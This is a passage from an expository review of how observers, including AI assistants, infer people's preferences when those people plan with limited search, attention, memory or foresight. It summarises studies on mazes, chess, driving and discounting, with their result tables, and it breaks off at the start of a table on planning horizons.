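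Suppose the person in the donut example knows where the café is, but at each corner considers only what they could reach with their next step. Nothing is that close at the start, so they pick a direction at random, and they do the same at the next corner. The second donut shop is now one step away, and they go in.

The café is still two steps beyond the shop, so the person never compares it with a donut. They would have taken this walk with the same probability whether the café was worth one donut or twenty. By Bayes' rule, the walk does not change the observer's estimate of the café's value. The observer learns only that a donut was worth one more step. Under the standard Boltzmann model, the observer would infer from the same walk that the person prefers donuts, and under the hyperbolic model with k = 1, that the café is worth between 2 and 3 donuts.

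The walk is also evidence about the budget, because without noise or discounting, only a one-step search produces it. Someone who liked donuts and looked two steps ahead would have gone straight to the nearer shop. With three or four steps, they would have considered both donut shops and chosen the nearer. With five, they would have gone either to the nearer shop or all the way to the café.

The one-step search explanation requires some luck. If there are four directions at each corner, the chance of taking the first two steps in the right directions is 1 in 16. The hyperbolic explanation doesn't depend on luck, but it requires the café's value to fall in a narrow range. An observer who thinks the two kinds of person are equally common should favour the one-step search only if the prior probability of that range is below about 1 in 16.

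An assistant that suspects that a person searches only a few steps ahead could mention the café at the start and see whether the person goes there. Jacob and colleagues similarly suggest giving the agent in their maze a hint at the start about which way to go. If the person has a rough sense of what lies beyond the search budget, however, the walk would again be evidence about the café, because even a vague feeling that the good restaurants are to the north would steer the first two steps.

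### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on one simulated task and two sets of human data. In each case, they compared it with a model that explained differences in performance by fitting a different parameter. This was the rationality parameter in the mazes and colour games, and in chess it was a number that controls how the search divides its effort between promising and unexplored moves. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

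| Task | How the data were grouped | Search budget | Other parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | By agent | 44 | 20 |
| Colour games | By players' skill | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colour games | By difficulty | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Chess | By player's rating | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Chess | By opponent's rating | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess | By time allowed | 44.15 | 43.61 |

The large gain is in the mazes, where the researchers generated the data from their own model. Five simulated agents, with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves, headed for exits with different rewards. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted values of β hardly differed between the agents. This shows that the fitting works when the model is right. The comparison is also weak, because the Boltzmann model was right 20% of the time, while guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

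The researchers set the rewards in the maze experiment, so they could have measured how well the method recovers them, but they report no score for this. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to errors in the inferred rewards. Some of the prediction errors must also come from chance, because the simulated agents chose partly at random.

The colour games come closer to testing whether a model can recover what a real person wanted. A speaker sees three colours and describes one of them, the target, so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. With a budget of 0, the speaker uses whatever word fits the colour. With a budget of 1, the speaker considers which colour a literal-minded listener would pick, and might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is an even better purple.

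The experimenters knew every target, so they could check whether each model identified it from the speaker's words. Over 46,994 rounds, inferring the budget made almost no difference to accuracy. A model with no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, higher than the budget model's score when the rounds were grouped by difficulty. The words and the colours were usually enough to identify the target. The inferred budgets were still plausible. Under them, the weakest players appeared to speak literally, and the stronger ones sometimes reasoned about the listener.

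In chess, the budget is the number of positions the player examines. It rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. The effect of time is especially good evidence that the budget measures something real, because a player with more time can think for longer. Move prediction improved consistently but only slightly, by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. The chess experiments didn't test joint inference, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win and fitted the values of positions to about 6 million moves before they estimated any budgets.

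### Goals behind failed plans

A search that stops early can also lead to failure. Someone who leaves for work without thinking as far as the return home may forget their keys and lock themselves out. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a little, act, and plan again:

1. The person draws a search budget, meaning a number of states to examine. Very small and very large budgets are both unlikely.
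2. They search for a route to the goal, favouring states that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, they adopt the plan leading to the last state they examined, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. They follow the plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, and then return to the first step.

The second step uses a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each state s, it adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining cost, h(s), and examines s with probability proportional to exp(−[c(s) + h(s)] / γ), where γ controls how random the search is. This probability has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, but here the randomness affects which states the person considers while planning, and they carry out the resulting plan exactly.

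To infer a goal, the observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that match it, and extends a plan only if the person has reached its end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The method needs much less computation because the observer never has to solve the whole problem in advance for every possible goal. In a puzzle with about 100,000 states, the start-up calculation took 3.3 seconds, compared with 3,326 seconds for a standard Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann choices.

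That puzzle, Doors, Keys & Gems, is a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors. Each key works once. In one example, a player who wants the red gem uses a key on the first of two doors and gets stuck at the second, having left two other keys behind. Under the Boltzmann model, a player who wanted the red gem would have planned far enough ahead to collect those keys. So when the first door opens, the model lowers the probability that the player wants the red gem and raises the probability for a yellow one, the only gem still reachable without a key. Under the limited-search model, the probability for the red gem rises, because opening the door is a natural mistake for someone who wants it.

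Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two versions of the Boltzmann method. One calculated values for randomly sampled states. The other was given in advance the states the player would visit and concentrated on those. This would be impossible in real use, but it shows what the Boltzmann model can do when it isn't limited by computation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the true goal ranked first after one quarter and after three quarters of the player's actions.

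| Task | Possible goals | Limited search | Boltzmann, random states | Boltzmann, known states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 53, then 67 | 33, then 92 | 42, then 86 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74, then 74 | 33, then 33 | 44, then 80 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 78, then 91 | 42, then 56 | 73, then 96 |
| Detecting network intruders | 20 | 65, then 87 | 5, then 5 | 94, then 100 |

The limited-search model usually identified the goal earlier, but by three quarters of the way through, the Boltzmann model with known states was ahead on all four tasks. Its assumption about human error was apparently good enough by then, and the failures of the other Boltzmann version came mostly from unfinished calculations. The players were simulated, and those who made mistakes came from the limited-search model, which should have favoured that model.

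Five people also played two of the games, 30 times each. The limited-search method ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in the spelling game, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing. This is direct evidence that the method can recover real people's goals, but the sample was very small and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't give a Boltzmann score for the same games.

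They also asked eight people to infer the goals of players in ten recorded games, six of which involved mistakes or failure. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for the limited-search model and 0.51 for the Boltzmann model with known states. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up, added two other kinds of error. A player could take an unintended action or temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, such as by spelling "paer" instead of "pear". The full model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling game (27 people).

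Alanqary and colleagues then removed one kind of error at a time from the full model. Each simpler model did well on some mistakes and badly on others. In the maze, models that allowed only slips did slightly better than the full model when players slipped, and much worse when they planned badly. In the spelling game, the Boltzmann model inferred from "paer" that the player wanted "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there. But it matched people well when players planned badly in that game, probably because such a mistake takes only one or two moves to undo, which random noise can account for.

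So a limited search matters most when a mistake is serious or impossible to undo. The experiment doesn't show how often people make such mistakes, because the researchers designed the games to contain them. The observers also chose from a short list of possible goals, a restriction that later work relaxes. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates candidate goals from what the observer sees, and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) represents the goals of a robot's teacher as short computer programs. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* also models errors from both limited search and random choice. The person roughly estimates the actions' values through a limited search, then chooses among them by the Boltzmann rule.

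### Do people search as much as it is worth?

In each of these models, the observer fits the search budget or draws it from a fixed distribution rather than deriving it. A resource-rational person would search for longer when the search is more likely to improve their decision.

Psychologists have tested this by making the search visible. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web to collect points. Each spot had a hidden value between −10 and 10 points, which participants could reveal by clicking before they moved. Each click meant a three-second wait. The experimenters estimated from participants' behaviour how many points avoiding that wait was worth to them, and could then calculate the best order of clicks and the best moment to stop.

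In the first experiment, the best strategy was mostly to follow up the most promising path found so far. The 95 participants did this with 82% of their clicks, compared with 52% for random clicking. They scored about 0.9 fewer points per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.9 more than random clicking.

People also changed their strategy when the experimenters moved the large gains and losses. Participants tended to check the start of several paths when these were on the first step, and to follow one path to its end when they were on the last. The cost-benefit model predicted clicks better than combinations of simpler rules in seven of eight environments. The main exception was people's habit of searching forwards from the start, which only slightly reduced their performance. When participants could click anywhere and the rewards were equally variable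 throughout, 92% of their clicks followed on from a spot they had already revealed, compared with 76% under the best strategy.

These results support the cost-benefit account for small, predictable problems in which people get practice and immediate feedback. Clicking may also differ from thinking. An observer who wants to infer preferences also cannot normally see the clicks. The first web had only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, so seeing someone's route reveals very little about how they chose it.

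Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) studied search without clicks in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. Participants traced a path through a grid on their phones, collecting every gem without crossing the same point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the opening moves of 65 people with those of eight versions of a planner, each looking a different number of gems ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzle required matched people's moves best.

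People who kept looking until they found a path that worked might produce the same pattern, without weighing the effort of searching further against its benefits. Either way, an observer shouldn't assume that someone has one fixed search depth. An estimate from easy puzzles would be too low for hard ones, and the observer might then attribute a far-sighted move in a hard puzzle to a change in what the person wants.

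In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the depth vary from moment to moment. Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward after that. A separate network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. They applied the method to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway.

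In new episodes, the method predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Holding the mix of depths fixed within each episode gave 61.7% for pedestrians and 67.5% for drivers, so some of the gain came from letting foresight change with the situation. Copying people's actions directly, without inferring a reward, predicted best, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers.

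The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Kim and colleagues report that the rewards from their method and the standard one had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Rewards from repeated runs of their own method correlated only slightly better, at about 0.80 and 0.87. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so the experiment can't show whether either method inferred them correctly.

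## Deriving errors from limited attention, memory and foresight

Planning further ahead doesn't help someone who has overlooked something important. A driver can plan the next ten manoeuvres carefully and still skid on ice they didn't notice. People who forget what they saw, or who can't imagine a distant outcome clearly, also plan sensibly from incomplete or inaccurate information. Researchers have derived models of human error from each of these limits on attention, memory and foresight.

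### Planning with part of the picture

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the picture that a person plans with a construal. In their example, someone pulling a coffee table across a living room has left the couch out of their construal, so the plan seems fine until they back into the couch. Their theory, value-guided construal, scores each construal C as follows:

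value of C = reward from following the best plan for C − number of objects in C

The person plans in the simplified world but collects the reward in the real one. An object is worth including only if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort of keeping it in mind.

Suppose the person in the donut example wants a donut, which is worth 6, and has no interest in the café. Each step subtracts 1 from their total reward, and so does each shop they keep in mind.

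| Donut shops considered | Plan | Reward | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer one only | Walk 2 steps | 4 | 3 |
| Second one only | Walk 3 steps | 3 | 2 |
| Both | Walk 2 steps | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The best construal contains only the nearer shop. The theory also allows for noise, so the probability of choosing a construal rises exponentially with its value. If the probability is proportional to exp(value), 21% of the time the person considers only the second shop and walks to it.

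Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes that each contained a fixed cross of walls and seven other obstacles. 161 people each navigated twelve mazes, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. In later mazes, some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one, so an obstacle's usefulness could be separated from its closeness to the path. The theory predicted which of these obstacles people remembered, and which they uncovered with a computer mouse when all the obstacles started out hidden.

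The researchers also compared the theory with ten other explanations, including distance from the path and the by-products of an ordinary search. On all nine measures, removing value-guided construal from the combined model caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit. This is good evidence that people simplify with a purpose. But every participant was trying to reach a marked square, so the researchers did not have to infer anyone's goal.

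### Inferring what a driver ignores

Attention also depends on habit. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota looks for ice, while someone from southern California may not. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues add such habits to the theory in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*:

P(C | s) ∝ exp(value of C + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C))

Here nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i in the construal, and λᵢ is the strength of the habit. When λᵢ is positive, the person notices that type of object more than its usefulness justifies, and when it is negative, they overlook it. If the second donut shop has a large sign and λ for large signs is 2, the chance that the person considers only that shop rises from 21% to 42%.

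The observer can't see the construal, so they add up the possibilities, much as Jacob and colleagues do with search budgets:

P(actions | λ) = Σ P(C | s₁, λ) × Π P(aₜ | sₜ, C)

The sum runs over construals and the product over the person's actions. The observer then looks for the λ that makes the actions most probable. In the donut example, if λ = 0 and λ = 2 seem equally likely beforehand, one walk to the second shop raises the probability of λ = 2 to 67%.

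This calculation requires the observer to know that the person wanted a donut. Banerjee and colleagues assume a known reward function and infer the bias, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

They first tested the method on a small grid. A driver received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a traffic cone, and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. Ice made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each with λ values between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars, and recorded five trips by each driver in each of 25 scenarios. The method recovered the habits for cones and ice well, but the habit for parked cars much less accurately.

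This is because a bias is less likely to change behaviour when the mistake it would cause is more serious. Driving into a parked car reduces the reward by about 200, counting the lost goal, so even a λ of −50 can't outweigh the benefit of noticing a car in the way. Drivers with λ at −50 and at 50 both steer around it. If the car isn't in the way, overlooking it changes nothing. Hitting a cone reduces the reward by only 10, so a λ of −20 is enough to make a driver drive into one.

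This result assumes that people overcome a habit of not looking when the stakes are high. But drivers do sometimes hit parked cars, and someone who hasn't noticed a car can't weigh the danger of hitting it. If the assumption holds, observers could learn more from scenes where overlooking a car carries only a small risk. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) pursues the general idea of choosing environments that reveal the limits on a person's planning.

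Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same driving by changing the reward. They gave the standard method the true reward function of a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice, then let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount factor. The best fit was poor. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed only the first and sometimes missed the goal. A bonus for ice describes someone who knows the car may slip and accepts it, whereas the simulated driver expected a dry road. The researchers picked this scenario to show that the standard method can fail, so the result doesn't show how often it fails.

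The most realistic test used ten traffic scenes from recordings published by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Each of 215 simulated drivers paid attention to one other vehicle at a time, with habits of attention that depended on where the vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was getting closer. To avoid planning separately for every construal, the researchers used one trained driving program and hid from it all the other vehicles except the one the driver was attending to. The method recovered the habits reliably from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. The surrounding traffic followed real human paths, but the drivers whose attention the method estimated were all computer programs, so the test provides little evidence about whether human attention works this way.

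In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) infer the reward and the construal together. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. The building is unlocked, but she assumes it is locked and gets her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who thinks she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

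Rane and colleagues recreated this in three mazes. A simulated walker overlooked the gaps in the walls, so it could reach its preferred goal in only one maze and went to the other goal in the remaining two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred the goal it had visited twice. The joint method inferred the correct preference, because a walker who preferred the goal visited twice would have gone there in all three mazes.

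Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% also got it right, compared with 98% or 99% for three easier walkers. The instructions had told them that walkers might miss the gaps, so they knew which error to look for. The joint method had the same advantage, since it considered only two construals, one with the gaps and one without.

### Acting on a faulty memory

Someone who notices everything can still act on a false belief if they forget some of it. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a person whose record of past observations decays or changes over time. At each step, the person uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely state of the world from the current record, then chooses nearly the best action for that belief. Because old entries can change, the person's belief may become less accurate even when nothing new has happened.

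The test is a T-shaped maze. A simulated person has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, go back up the corridor and turn towards the matching object at the top. At every step, the person forgets each sighting with probability θ. With θ = 0.4, the person has a 22% chance of still remembering a single sighting after three steps.

The simulated people learned to work around their forgetfulness. With perfect memory, they looked at the object once and went straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 they looked several times, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes went back to check. With no memory, they skipped the bottom room and guessed. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude from the return trips that the person likes the bottom room.

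To infer θ, the observer keeps a set of guesses about it and, for each guess, a set of records that the person might now remember. After each action, the observer does the following:

1. Simulate one more step of forgetting for every record.
2. Work out what a person with each record would believe, and how likely that person would be to take the observed action.
3. Give more weight to the records and values of θ that made the action likely.

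The average error in θ had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was below 0.01 after 100 steps. In one run, the observer's estimate wavered between the true value, 0.4, and 0.6 before settling on 0.4. The true values were always multiples of 0.1, and this constraint was built into the observer, which makes such small errors easier to achieve.

Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could stay quiet, remind the person what they had seen, or give them directions. It mostly stayed quiet with people who had good memories and reminded moderately forgetful people just before the turn. It gave directions to the most forgetful, who would have forgotten a reminder immediately. An assistant with no information except that these people made mistakes couldn't have chosen between reminding and directing them. But all the people in the study were simulated, and the observer was given the maze, the goal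 and the rule by which their memories decayed. Real forgetting is unlikely to follow such a simple rule.

### Impatience or poor foresight?

When foresight is limited, it can be hard to tell whether a person has made a mistake. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) describes a driver who sees a pothole in the distance, thinks it is small and drives into it. We would attribute this to the driver misjudging the pothole's size, not to caring less about the bump because it was in the future.

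Their model applies this to every delayed reward. Suppose a person is perfectly patient but has only a rough impression of a future reward. The impression s equals the true reward u plus random noise, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, as σ²t. The person also knows that rewards of this kind average μ, with variance v. By Bayes' rule, their best estimate is

μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + σ²t/v)

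The noisier the impression, the more the person relies on the average. If the average is zero, a reward of u at delay t seems, on average, worth u / (1 + kt), with k = σ²/v. This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, although the person doesn't discount the future.

The gym example from earlier gives the same result. Joining is worth −1, exercising −16 and the after-effects 30. With k = 1, a patient person with typical impressions estimates the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and joins. At the gym, they weigh −16 against an estimated 15 and go home. A Naive discounter does the same.

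The two people want different things from an assistant. The discounter knows what the after-effects are worth but gives them half weight at the gym door. More information about the benefits won't change that, and the assistant still has to judge which plan to help with. The patient person wants the full benefit but can't see it. The plan is worth 13 to them, so showing them the benefits more clearly would get them to exercise. They also have no reason to want a contract that punishes them for going home, because they don't expect to be tempted.

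Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard discounting model to the patient person's choices will recover D(t) as the discount function (scaled to equal 1 at zero delay). The scientist will also get the rewards right, up to their scale and a constant. The scientist's only error is to conclude that the person cares less about the future, and more choices of the same kind won't correct it.

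### Observations that could separate them

Better foresight should make the patient person's apparent discounting shrink, whereas a real taste for the present should stay the same. Gabaix and Laibson collect several findings that fit this:

| What changes | Finding |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | Monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in one that resembled foraging |
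| Time to think | People who had an hour to think before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently |
| Information | Teaching older workers how waiting raises their Social Security payments reduced early retirement by four percentage points |

These findings suggest that poor foresight explains part of people's apparent impatience, but they don't rule out a preference for the present. An impatient worker would also retire later on learning that the reward for waiting was larger than they had thought. An hour's wait gives people time to think, but it may also let a temptation pass. An observer could look at how much impatience remains once a person understands the choice well.

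Experience should also affect whether people want to restrict their own choices. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a 50-year-old who realises that he has to delete the chess app from his tablet to stop playing. By contrast, someone with poor foresight becomes more patient with experience and never wants such a restriction. Observers would have to be careful with this test, because a person who joins a gym every January and quits every February never experiences the benefits, and may not learn what exercise is worth even after ten years.

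In the model, a bad reward can also seem good from a distance if rewards of its kind are usually good. Discounting can't reproduce this, because it makes a bad reward seem less bad but never good. Suppose visits to a city are worth 1 on average, the next one will be worth −1, and σ²/v is 0.1. On average, the person expects to enjoy the visit whenever it is more than 10 periods away.

In the cleanest test, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, removed the delay. They asked people to value immediate payments, described so that working out the amount took the same kind of calculation as discounting a delayed one. Impatience couldn't affect the answers, yet the valuations followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently. Enke and Graeber found that this uncertainty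 strongly predicts whether people follow expert advice, which makes more sense if they are struggling with the problem than if they prefer to be paid sooner.

This is strong evidence that mistakes can produce the whole curve, at least for money. The published version, *Complexity and Time* (2025), is about monetary discount rates. The difficulty of calculating with delayed payments may have little to do with why people leave the gym or light a cigarette. An observer who fits k to someone's choices therefore shouldn't assume that k measures weakness of will or poor foresight.

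### Who chooses the costs?

Derived models are meant to spare the researcher from specifying each bias by hand. A sceptic can reply that the researcher still specifies the biases indirectly, by choosing which resource is scarce, how heavily its use is penalised and how the person uses it.

Gabaix and Laibson's work illustrates the objection well. In another version of their model, a future event consists of N details, and the person imagines only n of them, so the event gets a weight of n/N. The shape of the discount curve then depends on the assumed cost of imagining:

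- If each detail takes one unit of effort per period of delay and the person has a fixed amount of effort to spend, the weight falls in proportion to 1/t beyond some delay. With 10 details and 20 units of effort, the weight is 1 at two periods, 0.5 at four and 0.2 at ten.
- If the cost doesn't depend on the delay, everything in the future gets the same reduced weight.
- If the cost rises exponentially with the delay, discounting is exponential and preferences don't reverse with time.

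Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that no evidence yet shows which kind of cost is right. A researcher who wants a particular curve can therefore find a cost that yields it.

The choice of algorithm matters as much. Working out which objects are safe to ignore seems to require planning with all of them first, which uses up the computation that ignoring them was meant to save. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people instead start with an almost empty mental picture and add an obstacle only when their imagined path runs into it. This model explained Ho and colleagues' data better than value-guided construal did in the three experiments that Chen and colleagues highlight. In one where people uncovered obstacles with a mouse, its correlation with behaviour was 0.88, compared with 0.65 for value-guided construal.

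Chen and colleagues then designed a task in which the two theories, which both start from limited attention, make opposite predictions. People predicted which of five bins a falling ball would land in. The ball was certain to touch some obstacles that made no difference to the result, and had an even chance of touching others that made a large difference. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that made a large difference, but people better remembered the ones the ball was certain to touch. The correlation with people's memory was −0.65 for value-guided construal and 0.84 for the new model.

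Which method uses attention most efficiently depends on the assumed penalties for computation and for keeping objects in mind, so assuming that people use their attention efficiently isn't enough to choose between theories. In simulated mazes, Chen and colleagues' method was the most efficient under most combinations of penalties. When the penalty for keeping objects in mind was low, value-guided construal was the most efficient if computation had no penalty, and considering everything was the most efficient if computation had a high penalty.

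Resource-rational theorists acknowledge these choices. Ho and colleagues say that they measured cost by counting objects to assume as little as possible about the algorithm, that other costs are possible, and that their procedure isn't meant to describe the steps people take. Their defence is that they fixed the cost and registered their predictions before testing them. Researchers can also estimate a cost instead of assuming it. Rawat and Rust describe models of rational inattention, in which gathering information has a cost. These models recover both that cost and the reward function from people's choices.

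The reply convincingly defends the theories as psychology. Value-guided construal made a prediction about falling balls that proved wrong, while a rule that a particular driver overlooks ice predicts nothing about them. Gabaix and Laibson's model also predicts how discounting should change with experience and information, which a hand-specified k does not. Derived models have to fit more kinds of evidence, so researchers have more chances to find out that they chose the wrong cost.

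The objection is stronger when the aim is to infer what someone wants. Banerjee and colleagues still had to list the habits of attention in advance, and estimating a cost from choices still requires the researcher to decide what form it takes, which can heavily affect the result. Suppose a smoker gives up some health 30 years from now for a cigarette today. If distant illness is hard to picture and k is 1, the choice shows only that the health is worth less than 31 times as much as the cigarette. If the illness is easier to picture and k is 0.1, that limit falls to 4 times. The choice alone can't show which k is right, so the researcher has to measure separately how clearly the smoker can picture the illness, or test whether picturing it more clearly changes what the smoker does.

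## Assuming the wrong bias, or the wrong strength of it

A researcher who can't measure how clearly the smoker pictures a distant illness has to guess, and may model the right bias at the wrong strength. They might also make a larger mistake, such as modeling a related bias instead of the true one (for example, a fixed planning horizon for someone who discounts hyperbolically), or leaving bias out and assuming Boltzmann noise.

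Watching the person for longer may not reveal the mistake. Biechy and colleagues proved this for a bias that distorts every outcome in the same way, but left open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

### How a wrong model can predict well

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100 correctly, but if a small flaw makes it wrongly predict two days off, it gets only 98 right. A researcher who keeps whichever model predicts best would then keep the wrong one. The mistake matters when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the wrong model predicts that the person will ignore the shortcut and keep working.

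They also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward by doing the work, whichever day she does it, and the finished paper is worth slightly less for each day of delay. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. Alice waits until the last day.

One version of the observer assumed that Alice planned optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote it, the estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because this observer could explain the whole sequence only as noise. Another version allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted hyperbolically, and inferred from her behavior whether she did and how strongly. It never became confident that the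 paper was worth less to her than the effort.

### Changing one term at a time

Chan and colleagues compared different human models systematically. Each bias changes one part of the equation for Q (the Bellman equation), and a single number sets its strength:

| Part changed | Bias | How the simulated person plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Replaces the maximum with an average that favours better actions, depending on β |
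| Transition function | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales, so a large n makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
| Transition function | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value) and rescales |
| Reward | Loss aversion | Takes logarithms of gains and losses, and multiplies losses by c |
| Sum of present and future | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
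| Discounting | Myopia | Uses a lower γ, or looks only h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Shrinks future value by an amount that depends on k |

Chan and colleagues ran their main tests on 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly to all 64, so any error came from the behaviour or the human model, not from approximation in the calculation. They repeated parts of the study in a small grid of ice, holes and rewards, and in a driving simulator.

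### Worse than not watching at all

Chan and colleagues found that when the person was biased, an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise with β fixed at 10 could have a higher log loss than the 4.2 that comes from ignoring the behaviour. This wrong assumption increased the loss by much more than the loss varied between biases when the observer modelled each one correctly.

In one example from the grid, a person walks to a reward at the bottom although there may be a better one at the top. The person looks at most four steps ahead, and the top reward is further away. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the person considered both rewards, and concludes that the top one can't be much larger.

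A simpler case shows how watching someone can make an observer's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a person values a nearby snack at 1 and a meal at a distant café at either 0 or 4, with equal probability, and doesn't mind the walk. The person is too short-sighted to consider the café and takes the snack either way, so the choice contains no information about the meal. An observer who knows this keeps the prior, which has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

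A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 assigns a 5% probability to a person taking the snack if they value the meal at 4, and 73% if they value it at 0. After the person takes the snack once, the observer assigns a 6% probability to the meal being worth 4. Its log loss is 2.80 if the meal is worth 4 and 0.06 if it is worth 0, an average of 1.43. After three snacks the average rises to 4.1 because, as with the smoker, the observer treats each repeat of the mistake as new evidence.

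### Roughly the right bias

Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, this still led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann noise.

The donut example suggests why. If the person's true k is 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the observer infers that the café is worth between 1.75 and 2 donuts instead of between 2 and 3. The observer correctly infers which meal the person prefers but somewhat underestimates how strongly. An assistant relying on this estimate would take the person to the right place, but it might misjudge whether the café was worth two and a half times the price. The error becomes serious if the observer assumes a k of 0.25 or less, because only noise can then explain the walk.

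Assuming one form of myopia could also help when the person had another. Chan and colleagues simulated people who looked a fixed number of steps ahead and had the observer assume steep discounting instead, then swapped the two. Both substitutions worked better than assuming the Boltzmann model. The two kinds of myopia often treat distant rewards in nearly the same way. With γ = 0.5, a reward five steps away counts for about 3% of its value, while someone who looks four steps ahead gives it no weight at all. Under either model, the observer can infer little about a distant reward's value from seeing someone walk past it.

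This is encouraging, but both biases that Chan and colleagues swapped were forms of myopia. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an observer mistakes, for example, optimism for loss aversion. Tests on small random worlds also can't show how much harm a slightly wrong model could do in the worst case.

A reward function can fit the behaviour perfectly even when the assumed strength of the bias is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different rates. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function reproduces the experts' behaviour, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one does (up to a constant), and it may not be the true one.

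Assuming the wrong strength of a bias can even help. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that when there are few demonstrations, assuming a shorter horizon than the expert's real one improves how well the inferred reward function applies to new states. This is probably because a shorter horizon gives the observer fewer ways to overfit a small sample. The paper recommends inferring the horizon together with the reward function, even if a researcher knows the true horizon.

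### What short-sighted drivers reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the observer has the right model of the bias. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

Their driving task shows this clearly. A simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while staying close to a target speed. There are four equally likely reward functions, which differ only in how much the driver cares about speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. The observer knows how many steps ahead the driver plans:

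| Planning horizon | Log loss |
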